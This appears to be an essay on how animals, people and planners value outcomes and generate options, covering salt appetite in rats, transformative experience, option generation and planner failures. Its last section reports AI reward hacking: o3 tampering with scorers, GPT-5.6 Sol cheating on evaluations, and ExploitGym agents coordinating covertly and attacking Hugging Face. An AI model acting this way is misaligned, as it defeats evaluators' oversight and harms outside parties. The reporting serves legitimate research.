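In the salt experiment, no steps separated the cue from the taste, since the brine came as the lever withdrew. The difference between salt and sugar probably isn't the main reason for the contrasting results. In an experiment that Dickinson and a colleague published in 1983, rats could get brine through one door and water through another. In Byrnes's simplified description, some rats pressed a lever to open the door to the brine, while the door to the water opened by itself. For the other rats, the doors were swapped. When the researchers made the rats salt-deprived and shut both doors, the two groups pressed the lever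 equally often, although only one group had got brine by pressing it.

They pressed more if they had tasted brine more often in that cage. So the new appetite affected their behaviour but didn't direct them to the action that had produced salt.

### Where the new value could come from

A stored value can't explain why the rats approached the salt lever, because they had learned to associate that lever with disgust. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) argues that the brain must have predicted the taste separately from how unpleasant it had been, then evaluated it according to the body's present state. In the value equation given earlier, the reward would then depend on the bodily state $m$ as well as the situation $s$. It is hard to explain where this reward, $r(s,m)$, comes from when the animal has never been in state $m$.

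One possibility is that the animal can *query its reward function* about hypothetical states. AlphaZero can do this because the rules of chess determine who has won in any final position it simulates. MuZero has to predict rewards instead, which it learns to do from the rewards it has observed. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes doubted that animals query their reward function, because an animal's reward depends on hormones, several brain regions and thousands of pain receptors, and he couldn't see how the brain would apply all of that to an imagined situation.

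The idea also has trouble with incentive learning. A rat that could work out how good sugar water would taste when it was thirsty should have pressed the right lever without first tasting sugar water in that state. Dayan and Berridge discuss a possible answer, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005. The planning system may compute the new value but with uncertainty, so habits based on stored values control the rat's behavior until a taste removes that uncertainty. A cue that directly precedes a taste might leave less uncertainty, because the rat doesn't also have to estimate whether its action will work. However, drugs that block dopamine weaken the motivating effect of reward cues without disrupting incentive learning, which suggests two different mechanisms. Dayan and Berridge consider the question open.

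Another family of theories makes reward depend on need. In the version that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, the body has a set point for each thing it regulates, *drive* measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the reduction in drive. Suppose the set point for sodium is 100, drive is the distance from it, and a squirt of brine adds 10. At a level of 100, the squirt raises drive from 0 to 10, so the reward is −10. At a level of 70, it lowers drive from 30 to 20, so the reward is +10. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this approach to salt appetite.

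This explains why the brine became rewarding, but not by itself why the lever became attractive before the animals had enjoyed the brine. An agent that only stored the rewards it had received would still avoid the lever on the day of the test. To find the lever attractive, an agent would have to predict that brine was coming and apply the drive formula to its current sodium level.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) gives a formula for the sudden change. One version adds $\log \kappa$ to the stored reward prediction, where $\kappa$ depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the animal learned, $\kappa$ is 1, so $\log \kappa$ is 0 and a prediction of −2 stays at −2. If salt deprivation raises $\log \kappa$ to 5, the prediction becomes +3. Dayan and Berridge note that the formula describes the change without explaining how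 the brain computes it. The brain also needs to know which outcome a cue predicts, or it would apply the same correction to the sugar lever.

Storing reward in separate components would supply that information. In a 2022 preprint on "reward bases", Beren Millidge, Mark Walton and Rafal Bogacz propose that the brain learns a value estimate $V_i$ for each kind of reward and combines them according to current needs to get the value of situation $s$ in bodily state $m$:

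$$V(s,m) = \sum_i w_i(m)\, V_i(s).$$

Suppose the salt lever's stored value has only a salt component, equal to 5. If the weight on salt is −1 normally and +1 during salt deprivation, the lever's value changes from −5 to +5 as soon as the need arises. The animal doesn't have to imagine the future, so even a model-free learner could behave like Robinson and Berridge's rats. But something has to set the weight correctly in a state the animal has never been in. And if the components spread back to earlier actions as ordinary value estimates do, thirsty rats should have favoured the sugar lever immediately.

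### Innate responses to predicted tastes

In his 2020 essay, Byrnes suggested an explanation for both results. Part of the brain learns to recognize when the rest of the brain is expecting or imagining salt, he proposed, and an innate circuit rewards such thoughts if the body needs salt. In 2024 he marked the essay as deprecated because it contained many mistakes and confusions, and referred readers to his newer account.

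In the newer account, one large part of the brain learns a general value estimate for whatever the animal is thinking about. Many smaller parts learn to predict particular bodily events, such as a salty taste or nausea. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to these predictions according to the body's needs. A rat that sees the salt lever predicts a salty taste both before and after the injection, but the innate response to that prediction changes from bad to good. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, still changed their response to cues for salt, which fits the idea that deeper circuits produce the change.

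To explain how rats behave at the lever and the flap, Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily events weaken faster with each step from the outcome than the general value estimate does. Suppose a rat learned while hungry that food is worth 10, and now that it is full, its innate response to eating is −15. Suppose also that the general value estimate keeps 90% of its strength per step, the bodily prediction keeps 70%, and the two add up. At the flap, one step from eating, the total is $9 - 10.5 = -1.5$, so the rat leaves the flap shut. At the lever, three steps away, it is about $7.3 - 5.1 = 2.2$, so the rat presses. Once the rat has eaten the food while full, its general value estimate in that state falls, and it presses less.

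Byrnes illustrates this with a story from Dickinson. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he was close enough to see the melons, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified this case. After such an experience, even a distant thought of watermelon can make a person nauseous, so at least in humans some bodily predictions reach further than he had suggested.

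The account fits the pattern of near and far actions, but other accounts might too. An action further from the reward usually comes earlier, involves more steps and leaves more time for distraction, and the experiments described here don't separate these factors. Byrnes says that such results are hard to interpret even if his framework is right.

If the salt response is innate, an animal can value an outcome it has never enjoyed, because its score includes a rule it didn't learn. This would be another counterexample to the claim that an agent can weigh only what has brought it reward, but not to the argument about unscored differences, since the rule is part of the score. The thirsty rats show how a score can omit something even when the brain has the relevant information. On Byrnes's account, one part of the brain predicts the sugar water and another would respond well to drinking it, but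 when the rat is at the lever, the prediction is too weak to set off that response. The difference in how well the two drinks suit a thirsty animal is therefore unscored when the rat chooses between lever and chain.

### Experiences that people cannot value in advance

In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people face a version of this problem in some of their most important decisions. Standard decision theory tells a person to compare the expected values of her options,

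$$EV(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o),$$

where $U(o)$ is how much outcome $o$ is worth to her. Paul argues that for some outcomes she can't fill in $U(o)$. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit, doesn't know what tasting it is like, and so can't judge how good the taste would be for her. Having a first child is a much larger case, because it may also change what she cares about. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it both teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and changes her in this way.

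Her claim is about choosing rationally on the basis of what an experience would be like for oneself. She doesn't deny that people can form preferences about new experiences, or that they can sometimes judge them. She accepts that nobody has to be eaten by a shark to know that it would be bad, since it would be bad whatever it was like. For choices such as becoming a parent, she suggests that people can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

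Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, replied in 2015 that a person can treat $U(o)$ as uncertain. Suppose she values her life without a child at 5. From talking to parents who resemble her, she estimates a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 20 to her and a 40% chance of −10. Its expected value is then $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 10 = 8$, which is more than 5, so she should have the child even though she doesn't know what being a parent is like. Elizabeth Harman also defends relying on what other people report. People can often get such reports, whereas a rat can't ask other rats whether sugar water is good when thirsty.

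Paul objects that such a choice leaves out the person's own point of view. Someone who has never wanted a child would have to have one if, according to the figures, people like her end up happier. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to live by values one recognizes as one's own. But it doesn't show that the calculation is impossible, and a person can give her present wishes some weight in it.

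How much weight to give a person's future values is a separate problem, because someone deciding whether to have a child and the parent she may become can value the same life differently. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose she now values parenthood at 2 and a childless life at 8, but would value parenthood at 9 if she became a parent. If she stays childless, her values don't change. With equal weights for her present and future selves, parenthood gets 5.5 and the childless life 8, so she shouldn't have the child. Parenthood wins only if the future self gets more than about 86% of the weight. The method therefore needs a common scale for the values of different selves and a reason for choosing the weights, and people may reasonably disagree about both.

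Pettigrew's first reply resembles the way the delivery robot could decide to ask the warden for a route it had never imagined, and it has the same limit. If someone knows nothing that favours either of two unfamiliar fruits, both fruits get the same expected value, even if she would love one and hate the other. Like the thirsty rats, she has to taste them to find out which she likes.

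## Experiments on people: which options come to mind

Someone deciding what to cook tonight must first think of some dishes, unlike someone choosing between two unfamiliar fruits in front of her. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an *option* as a mental representation of an action that a person is considering. On this definition, a trip to a museum can be an option even if the museum is closed that day, but a dish that a person could easily cook is not an option if she doesn't think of it. A person's options therefore correspond to a planner's candidate set, and a dish she doesn't think of corresponds to an unproposed action.

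Psychologists have studied what determines this set, and whether people miss good actions that they would take if they thought of them.

### Thinking of a month

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues argue that stored values from past experience bring a few options to mind, and that people then judge those few by what matters now. Their evidence comes from nine experiments with 3,972 people. The fourth experiment is the easiest to follow, because the only possible answers were the twelve months of the year.

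The experiment began with a game in which a computer gave each month a random value from 1 to 12 points, with a different assignment for every participant. In each of 132 rounds, the participant chose between two months, saw what both were worth, and collected the points for the one she picked, with more points earning a larger bonus.

The researchers then set a new task and told participants that the old points had nothing to do with it. Participants had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Payment ranged from 1 cent for an A to 26 cents for a Z, so May was the best answer, at 25 cents, and February the worst, at 2. Afterwards, participants reported for each month whether it had come to mind while they were deciding.

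Among the 324 people in the analysis, months that had been worth more points came to mind more often, although the points no longer mattered. The odds of coming to mind were about 1.4 times as high for a 12-point month as for a 1-point month. For example, if the 1-point month came to mind 40% of the time, the 12-point month would come to mind about 49% of the time. Whether participants chose a month that had come to mind depended on its third letter, and its old points had no detectable effect.

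The effect on what came to mind is small. The ratio of 1.4 has a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1.9. Two follow-up experiments with 373 and 326 people found the same effect. One also varied how often participants had picked a month while keeping its points the same, and this made no clear difference. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, half the participants played a version in which every month took points away. For them, months with smaller losses were no more likely to come to mind than months with larger ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that only past gains may affect which options come to mind. Alternatively, people may think more readily of both good options and extreme ones, and with losses the two tendencies would cancel out.

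Experiments on dinner found a stronger pattern. In one, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and couldn't eat anything that had seeds, was moist or needed much chewing. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were ones they rated above average in general, but only 49% were above average for that evening. Of the foods they chose, 85% were above average for that evening.

In another experiment, some people had to name the dinner they would most want, and others the dinner they would least want. People in the second group were more than six times as likely to think of a food they liked as people in the first group were to think of a food they disliked. Part of this difference could arise because people know more dishes they like than dislike. A version that used months instead of dinners avoided that problem and found the same tendency, but the result was significant in only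 one of its two rounds of data collection.

Proposing options by their past value is wasteful in these tasks, because the researchers designed them so that old values would be little or no help. It usually saves time when the past is a reasonable guide. In a simulation by Morris and colleagues, an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up an action's stored value takes no time, working out its present value takes 1 unit, and carrying it out takes 25. An agent that works out every present value picks the best action but can act only once. An agent that relies on stored values alone can act 41 times, and one that works out present values for only the five actions with the highest stored values can act 34 times. When stored and present values were imperfectly correlated, the agents that earned the most compared between 2 and 12 actions. Agents that chose which actions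 to compare at random did much worse.

### Stopping a train with cheap cargo

A person who proposes actions by their past value should have trouble when the best action has usually been a bad one. Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, designed a computer game to test this. In each round, the player has five moves to walk around a grid with cargo, a train and a switch. Pushing a piece of cargo onto its target earns 1 or 2 points, depending on the cargo's value. The train advances one square per move and turns if the player flips the switch. If it hits cargo, it stops and the player loses as many points as that cargo is worth.

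Participants first practised for 60 rounds. Depending on the round, the best action was to push cargo onto its target, switch the train away from cargo, or push cargo out of the train's path. In some rounds, nothing could prevent a collision. The practice rounds never included a case in which losing low-value cargo would save high-value cargo.

The test included two such cases. In a *switch sacrifice*, the train is heading for valuable cargo, and the best plan is to turn it towards cheap cargo instead. In a *push sacrifice*, the best plan is to push cheap cargo in front of the train, which stops it before it reaches the valuable cargo. Either way, the player loses 1 point instead of 2. In the first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, everyone had to wait seven seconds before moving. In the second, with 136, some people had to wait seven seconds and others had to finish within seven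 seconds. The table gives the percentage of puzzles they solved:

| Best plan | First experiment, wait | Second experiment, wait | Second experiment, time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push cargo onto its target | 94.0 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| Switch the train away from cargo | 96.0 | 95.5 | 87.6 |
| Switch sacrifice | 94.5 | 96.3 | 84.3 |
| Push sacrifice | 62.5 | 59.7 | 36.9 |

A general reluctance to sacrifice cargo can't explain the low scores in the last row, because the switch sacrifice destroys cargo too. In the first experiment, after participants had solved one push sacrifice, their success rate on later ones also rose by 12.8 percentage points, on top of a gradual improvement over the test, but there was no such jump for switch sacrifices.

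Zhang and colleagues conclude that people usually failed to think of the push. During practice, pushing cargo in front of a train had only lost points, so its stored value was low and it seldom came to mind. Switching a train away from cargo had worked well, so people thought of the switch even when using it meant losing something.

### A machine planner on the same puzzles

The researchers then built a planner with this structure and tested it on the same puzzles. A neural network learned value estimates from 200,000 practice grids of the kinds people had trained on. The planner used these estimates to decide which moves to try first. It then simulated whole five-move sequences with a correct model of the game and updated the estimates with the results.

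With only a few simulations, the planner did much worse on push sacrifices than on the other puzzles, but the gap narrowed as it ran more. The network's estimates explain the difference, because they were about right for the kinds of puzzle it was trained on, too high for the switch sacrifice and too low for the push sacrifice.

The direction of the error matters because the planner tries moves with high estimates first, so it tests and corrects overestimates but tends to leave underestimates untested. Suppose waiting loses 2 points and each sacrifice loses 1. If the network estimates the switch at 0, the planner tries it, finds that it loses 1 point, and still ranks it above waiting. If the network estimates the push at −3, the planner tries waiting first, confirms that it loses 2 points, and has little reason to try the push.

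The planner could still find the push by accident, because it picked a random move a fifth of the time. With five moves available, it made any particular unpromising move about 4% of the time. If the push required two such moves in a row, about one simulation in 625 would include it. A planner that ran 100 simulations would then have a 15% chance of trying the push at least once, and one that ran 1,000 would have an 80% chance.

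The researchers also removed the network and started every estimate at zero. The planner then had no particular trouble with push sacrifices, and it improved similarly on all four kinds of puzzle as it ran more simulations. So the network's training caused the failures on push sacrifices, even though it helped with everything else.

### Whether people considered the push

Nobody recorded which moves the participants considered. Zhang and colleagues infer from the pattern of errors that participants failed to consider certain moves, but other explanations fit parts of that pattern. A participant might have thought of the push and rejected it, or incorrectly predicted its result.

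Zhang and colleagues reply that the game is so simple that a player would see the value of the push as soon as she thought of it. This is plausible, but the players had to coordinate their movement with the train's, and people make mistakes in such predictions. The jump in success after a first solution doesn't rule out misjudgment either, because someone who had considered the push and judged it badly would also improve after seeing it work. And since people solved 94.5% of the switch sacrifices overall, their success rate on those could hardly have jumped.

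Whether time pressure affected push or switch sacrifices more depends on how one measures the effect. People who had to wait solved 22.8 percentage points more push sacrifices than people under the time limit, and 12.0 points more switch sacrifices. But people under the limit failed only 15.7% of the switch sacrifices, so more time could have added at most 15.7 points. In relative terms, people who had to wait failed 76% fewer switch sacrifices and only 36% fewer push sacrifices. Extra time would also help someone who had thought of the push and was still working out where the train would go.

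A third experiment tested whether practice caused the trouble. Of the 398 people in the analysis, some practised and the others went straight from the instructions to the test. Everyone had a seven-second limit. With practice, people solved 66.0% of switch sacrifices and 17.4% of push sacrifices. Without practice, they solved 53.1% and 15.6%. The success rates were lower than in the second experiment, perhaps because each participant saw only three puzzles of each kind and had less chance to learn from them.

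Practice therefore helped with switches but made little difference to pushes, whereas in the machine, training made pushes worse. Most of the gap between the two sacrifices, 37.5 of 48.6 points, was already there in people who hadn't practised. If stored values cause this gap, people must have acquired most of them before the experiment. Zhang and colleagues think they did, since people often avoid collisions to prevent harm and seldom cause one for that purpose. But the experiment didn't measure what participants had already learned. Its results are stronger evidence that practice makes people think of switches than that it stops them from thinking of pushes.

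The researchers also fitted three planners to people's moves on the two kinds of sacrifice in the first experiment. They compared them by the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better:

| Planner | Criterion | Simulations that fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values guide the simulations | 47,104 | 6,405 |
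| Simulations only | 47,279 | 35,016 |
| Stored values only | 52,324 | None |

By the usual convention, a difference of more than 10 is strong evidence, so the combined planner clearly fits better. But its lead over simulations alone is small per move. If the fit counted all five moves in each of the 16 puzzles for all 255 people, the combined planner gave each actual move a probability only about 0.4% higher on average, in relative terms. The stronger argument against simulations alone is that pushes are no harder than switches for that planner, but they are harder for people.

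A more direct test would be to point out the push to participants and see whether they chose it. Jia and colleagues did something similar with robot planners by computing the score a planner would give to a plan known to work. If nearly everyone chose the push once they had heard of it, most of the failures would be due to not thinking of it. Zhang and colleagues expect that people would recognize a good solution if someone proposed it, but none of their three experiments tested this.

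### Memory and features

Past value isn't the only possible explanation of what comes to mind. A different group, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, start from the way memory works. In their account, thinking of fast-food chains leads to McDonald's because the two are closely linked in memory, whether or not a person likes McDonald's. She then chooses from whatever she has remembered. The probability that she picks item $i$ is

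$$P(i) \propto \sum_m P(m)\, P(i \mid m),$$

where $m$ is a possible set of remembered items, $P(m)$ the probability of remembering exactly that set, and $P(i \mid m)$ the probability of choosing $i$ from it.

For example, suppose McDonald's always comes to a person's mind and a small local restaurant comes to mind 30% of the time. When she thinks of both, she picks the local restaurant 70% of the time. She therefore goes there 21% of the time without a menu and 70% of the time with a menu that lists both.

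In the study, 2,811 people chose from six categories, such as fast-food chains, fruit and running shoes. Some saw a menu of 12 to 14 items, and others typed an answer without one. Another 256 people listed as many items as they could within 45 or 60 seconds. People without a menu chose easily remembered items such as McDonald's, apples and salmon more often than people with one.

The researchers estimated preferences from the choices with a menu and ease of recall from the lists. They combined the two to predict the choices without a menu, without adjusting anything to fit those choices. The combined model explained 94% of the variation in how often people chose each item, averaged over the six categories. Preferences alone explained 69% and recall alone 53%. A rule that people take the first item they remember explained 22%.

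Nike and Adidas show why both parts matter. People remembered the two brands almost equally often, but only Nike gained much when there was no menu. Someone who remembers Adidas usually remembers Nike too, and then tends to prefer Nike.

These predictions are about groups' choices, so they don't show what any one person remembered. Preference and ease of recall were also correlated, at 0.42 to 0.84 across the categories, which makes the influence of past value hard to separate from that of familiarity. The months experiment separates them better because a computer assigned the points at random. It doesn't rule out the memory account, since earning 12 points for a month could strengthen that month's links in memory. But simply picking a month more often had no clear effect.

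Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, propose a more general account in which value is only one of many features that guide the search. They expect people asked to name crimes to think of murder before jaywalking, whereas a search by value should bring up jaywalking first because it is less bad. They suggest that people search by whatever features they normally use to think about a category. For dinners, one such feature is how good the food is, and for zoo animals, one is how dangerous the animal is.

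To test this, they asked 123 people to list ten members of each of several categories. Other participants compared pairs of items, such as a panther and an owl, which produced a list of features for each category. Another group rated how well each feature described each item. The researchers then calculated how well each feature predicted which items came to mind. For instance, people thought more often of striking zoo animals and less often of quiet ones.

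Finally, 300 people had 30 seconds to name items with a given feature, such as zoo animals with large feet for their size. If a person took $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$ seconds over her $n$ answers, the researchers measured how easily she could search by that feature as

$$\frac{1}{t_1} + \frac{1}{t_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{t_n}.$$

Answers that took 2, 4 and 5 seconds give a score of 0.95, while a single answer after 20 seconds gives 0.05. The features that people could search by most easily also best predicted what came to mind. The correlation was 0.61 across all seven categories in the analysis and ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

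The correlation doesn't show that the features cause items to come to mind, and naming vegetables isn't making a decision. A later experiment, described in Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023), did involve a decision. Participants imagined taking children who were afraid of large animals to a zoo, with time to see only one animal. They first thought of large, striking and dangerous animals, then settled on a cute one. In *Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces*, Mills and Phillips (2023) describe this default as "somewhat impervious to conscious control".

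The feature account can also explain the months experiment. After 132 rounds of earning points, participants may have come to treat a month's points as one of its main features. The account is flexible enough to fit many results, so testing it requires predicting which features will matter before measuring what comes to mind. Mills and Phillips suggest teaching people about an unfamiliar category, varying which features are useful to know, and checking which members come to mind.

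All three accounts allow someone to overlook an option that she would have chosen if she had thought of it. They differ in how to make it come to mind. A person could try to make the option more rewarding, link it more closely to the situation in memory, or describe the problem in terms of a feature that the option has.

### Menus, advice and deliberate search

A menu makes up for poor recall by listing the options. For example, if a friend lists some restaurants without recommending any, a person can apply her existing preferences to places she wouldn't have thought of. If the list leaves out her favourite, she may do better by also relying on her memory.

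People also consider more options when they have longer to think. In a pilot study for the dinner experiments, 599 people had between 5 and 25 seconds to decide what they would like someone to cook for them. They reported considering 3.7 foods on average, and about 0.4 more for each additional ten seconds. These reports rely on people's memory of what they considered, which may be incomplete.

People can sometimes direct this search. Those who imagined having had dental surgery seem to have searched their memory partly for suitable foods, such as soft ones. Searching memory for months whose third letter comes late in the alphabet is much harder, but a person can instead go through the calendar from January to December, which brings up every month regardless of the points it had earlier. There are too many meals a person could cook to go through them all this way.

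Deliberate search therefore depends on having a suitable question or a list to work through. If a person has already decided to spend her holiday in a cottage, asking which country to go to won't make her think of a cruise. Kalis and colleagues describe such decisions as a hierarchy in which people choose between general options before more specific ones. To think of a cruise, she would have to go back to the question of what kind of holiday she wants. Deciding whether that is worth the time takes the same calculation that the delivery robot made before asking the warden.

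### How people acquire new goals

Advice and deliberate search add options, but a person still judges these options by what she already wants. People also come to want new things. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews two ways this can happen: *conditioned reinforcement* and imitation.

In conditioned reinforcement, something that regularly comes with a reward becomes rewarding itself. It is hard to show that an animal wants the new thing for its own sake, and not only because it expects the original reward to follow. Parkinson and colleagues tested this with rats in 2005. They showed the rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, then made the sugar unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. Afterwards, the rats could press a lever to see the cue without getting any sugar. They still pressed it, which suggests they had come to value the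 cue itself.

A standard formula for such learning updates the cue's value $V$ after each reward $R$:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha (R - V),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. With $R = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the value rises from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then about 4.9. If the sugar later becomes worthless, the cue keeps this value until the animal sees it again without a reward. The value then falls by a fifth each time.

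The planners described earlier use a value estimate only to extend the score further into the future. On Rigoli's account, the stored value becomes part of the reward used in later planning, so the cue changes from a means of getting sugar into an end. The faulty reward that made a robot hold on to a gate key had a similar effect, but in that case a designer made the change.

Most of the evidence for conditioned reinforcement comes from animals. In one study of people that Rigoli cites, participants in a gambling task avoided options that came with a cue associated with an earlier punishment. He suggests that people might also acquire abstract goals in this way. Someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents might conclude that she values respecting tradition, and then apply that value to new situations. Rigoli stresses that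 this is speculative.

Rigoli calls adopting another person's goal *imitative incentive learning*. Someone who sees a friend spend her weekends restoring old clocks may start to want to do the same. This differs from getting advice about how to achieve a goal one already has. Rigoli suggests that imitative incentive learning may have evolved because it helps people cooperate and use more of what others have learned.

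A person can go through either process without first judging that the new goal is worth having, and, as with parenthood, may be unable to judge this in advance. People also acquire new goals more easily at some ages than at others. Rigoli cites evidence that they form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults.

### Where people share the planner's limit

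Within a single decision, people have the same limit as a planner with a candidate set. Someone who doesn't think of May can't choose it, however well she understands the question. The machine planner's failure on push sacrifices also shows that judging the options accurately doesn't help if past experience keeps the right one from being considered. It is less certain whether this happened to the people in the train yard.

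People can change what they propose between decisions. After solving one push sacrifice, participants solved more of the later ones, while the machine did not learn from the test because nobody retrained its network. This difference is specific to these experiments, since machines can also learn what to propose, as Sampled MuZero does from its own searches.

People can also change which outcomes they count when choosing, which a planner with a fixed score cannot do. The delivery robot had no reason to take a path that avoids the flowers but is no quicker than its own route. A courier might at first ignore the crushed flowers too, but once she starts to care about them because a colleague does, she has a reason to take that path.

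## Observations of AI agents doing what their score left out

Like the imaginary delivery robot, real systems have earned high scores in ways their designers didn't intend. One of the clearest early cases was an electronic circuit that couldn't plan.

### A circuit that received its signal

Paul Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times a second without capacitors, the components that engineers normally use to set the timing. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how he left the design to an *evolutionary algorithm*, a program that tries many designs and breeds new ones from those with the highest scores. The program connected ten transistors through programmable switches on a real circuit board and measured the output. If $a$ is the strength of the signal, $f$ its average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest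 frequencies measured, the score for any signal above 60 Hz was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr),$$

where $k$ is a constant. The first term rewarded any strong signal, even noise. Layzell included it because transistors oscillate only at very precise settings, which the search was extremely unlikely to find by chance.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The program measured each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long. A signal that averages 23.75 kHz and stays between 22.5 and 25 kHz earns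 about 86% of the possible points for frequency, whether the circuit generates or receives it.

Nobody had proposed a radio, and the program had no world model that could predict one. Like the agents that learned to avoid whisky, it responded to an effect it didn't represent. It could do this because it built and measured every circuit, whereas a simulation would have included only the effects its author thought of. Some circuits that did oscillate also relied on their surroundings, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

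### Cheating on programming tasks

Unlike the circuit, language models can read a task's instructions, which gives them information about what the designer wants. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reports that some models still engaged in *reward hacking*. METR uses this term to mean getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or set-up of a task instead of solving it.

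In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the program's output with the correct answer and measured the program's running time, but it did not check whether the program had done the calculation. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

METR counted cases of such behaviour in an early version of o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks.

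| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, total | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a training script | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| RE-Bench: build a solver for coding contests | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| RE-Bench: write a fast graphics program | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| HCAST, total | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |

METR suggests that the rate of hacking was so much higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. The counts are probably too low, because METR's two search methods each missed cases that the other found, and METR read every RE-Bench run only for the three tasks where high scores had already led it to find hacking.

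METR also varied the instructions for the training script, with 20 runs for each wording. With the original wording, o3's first response planned a hack in 16 runs. The number was 19 when METR asked for methods that the designer likely intended, 16 when it told o3 not to cheat, 14 when it told o3 not to reward hack, and 14 when it said that the script would help research on Alzheimer's disease. Chance could account for these differences.

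When METR asked whether the plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did. So o3 could tell at least some cheats from honest solutions. Dragan worried about this kind of system, one that has the relevant information but optimizes for something else. However, o3 gave these answers afterwards, so they don't prove that it used this information when choosing what to do.

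### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR summarizes a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR treated those runs:

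| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we drop those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon would therefore be below eight hours, at eight hours or above eight hours, respectively.

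METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underrate it. Counting the run as a success credits the model with a task it bypassed. Dropping the runs left METR without data on several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

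The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both are based on the same behaviour. A score that ignores how a model succeeded can therefore badly misstate its ability. The estimates don't show why GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because a model that seeks high scores, one that repeats tricks from its training and one that misunderstands the rules could all produce the same counts. METR also believes prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats.

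In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Working to pass a check that nobody ran

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's scorer checked the flag but not how the agent had obtained it. The score also had no term for harm to anyone outside the test.

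About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

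By then the agents no longer needed answers, because within hours of making contact they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for ways to get past this check, which OpenAI had never implemented, and that effort led to the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

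The real score therefore can't explain the attack by itself. An agent that wanted the highest score and knew the scoring rule would have submitted the flag and stopped. These agents wrongly believed the check was stricter than it was, and they did more damage because they were trying to satisfy that stricter check.

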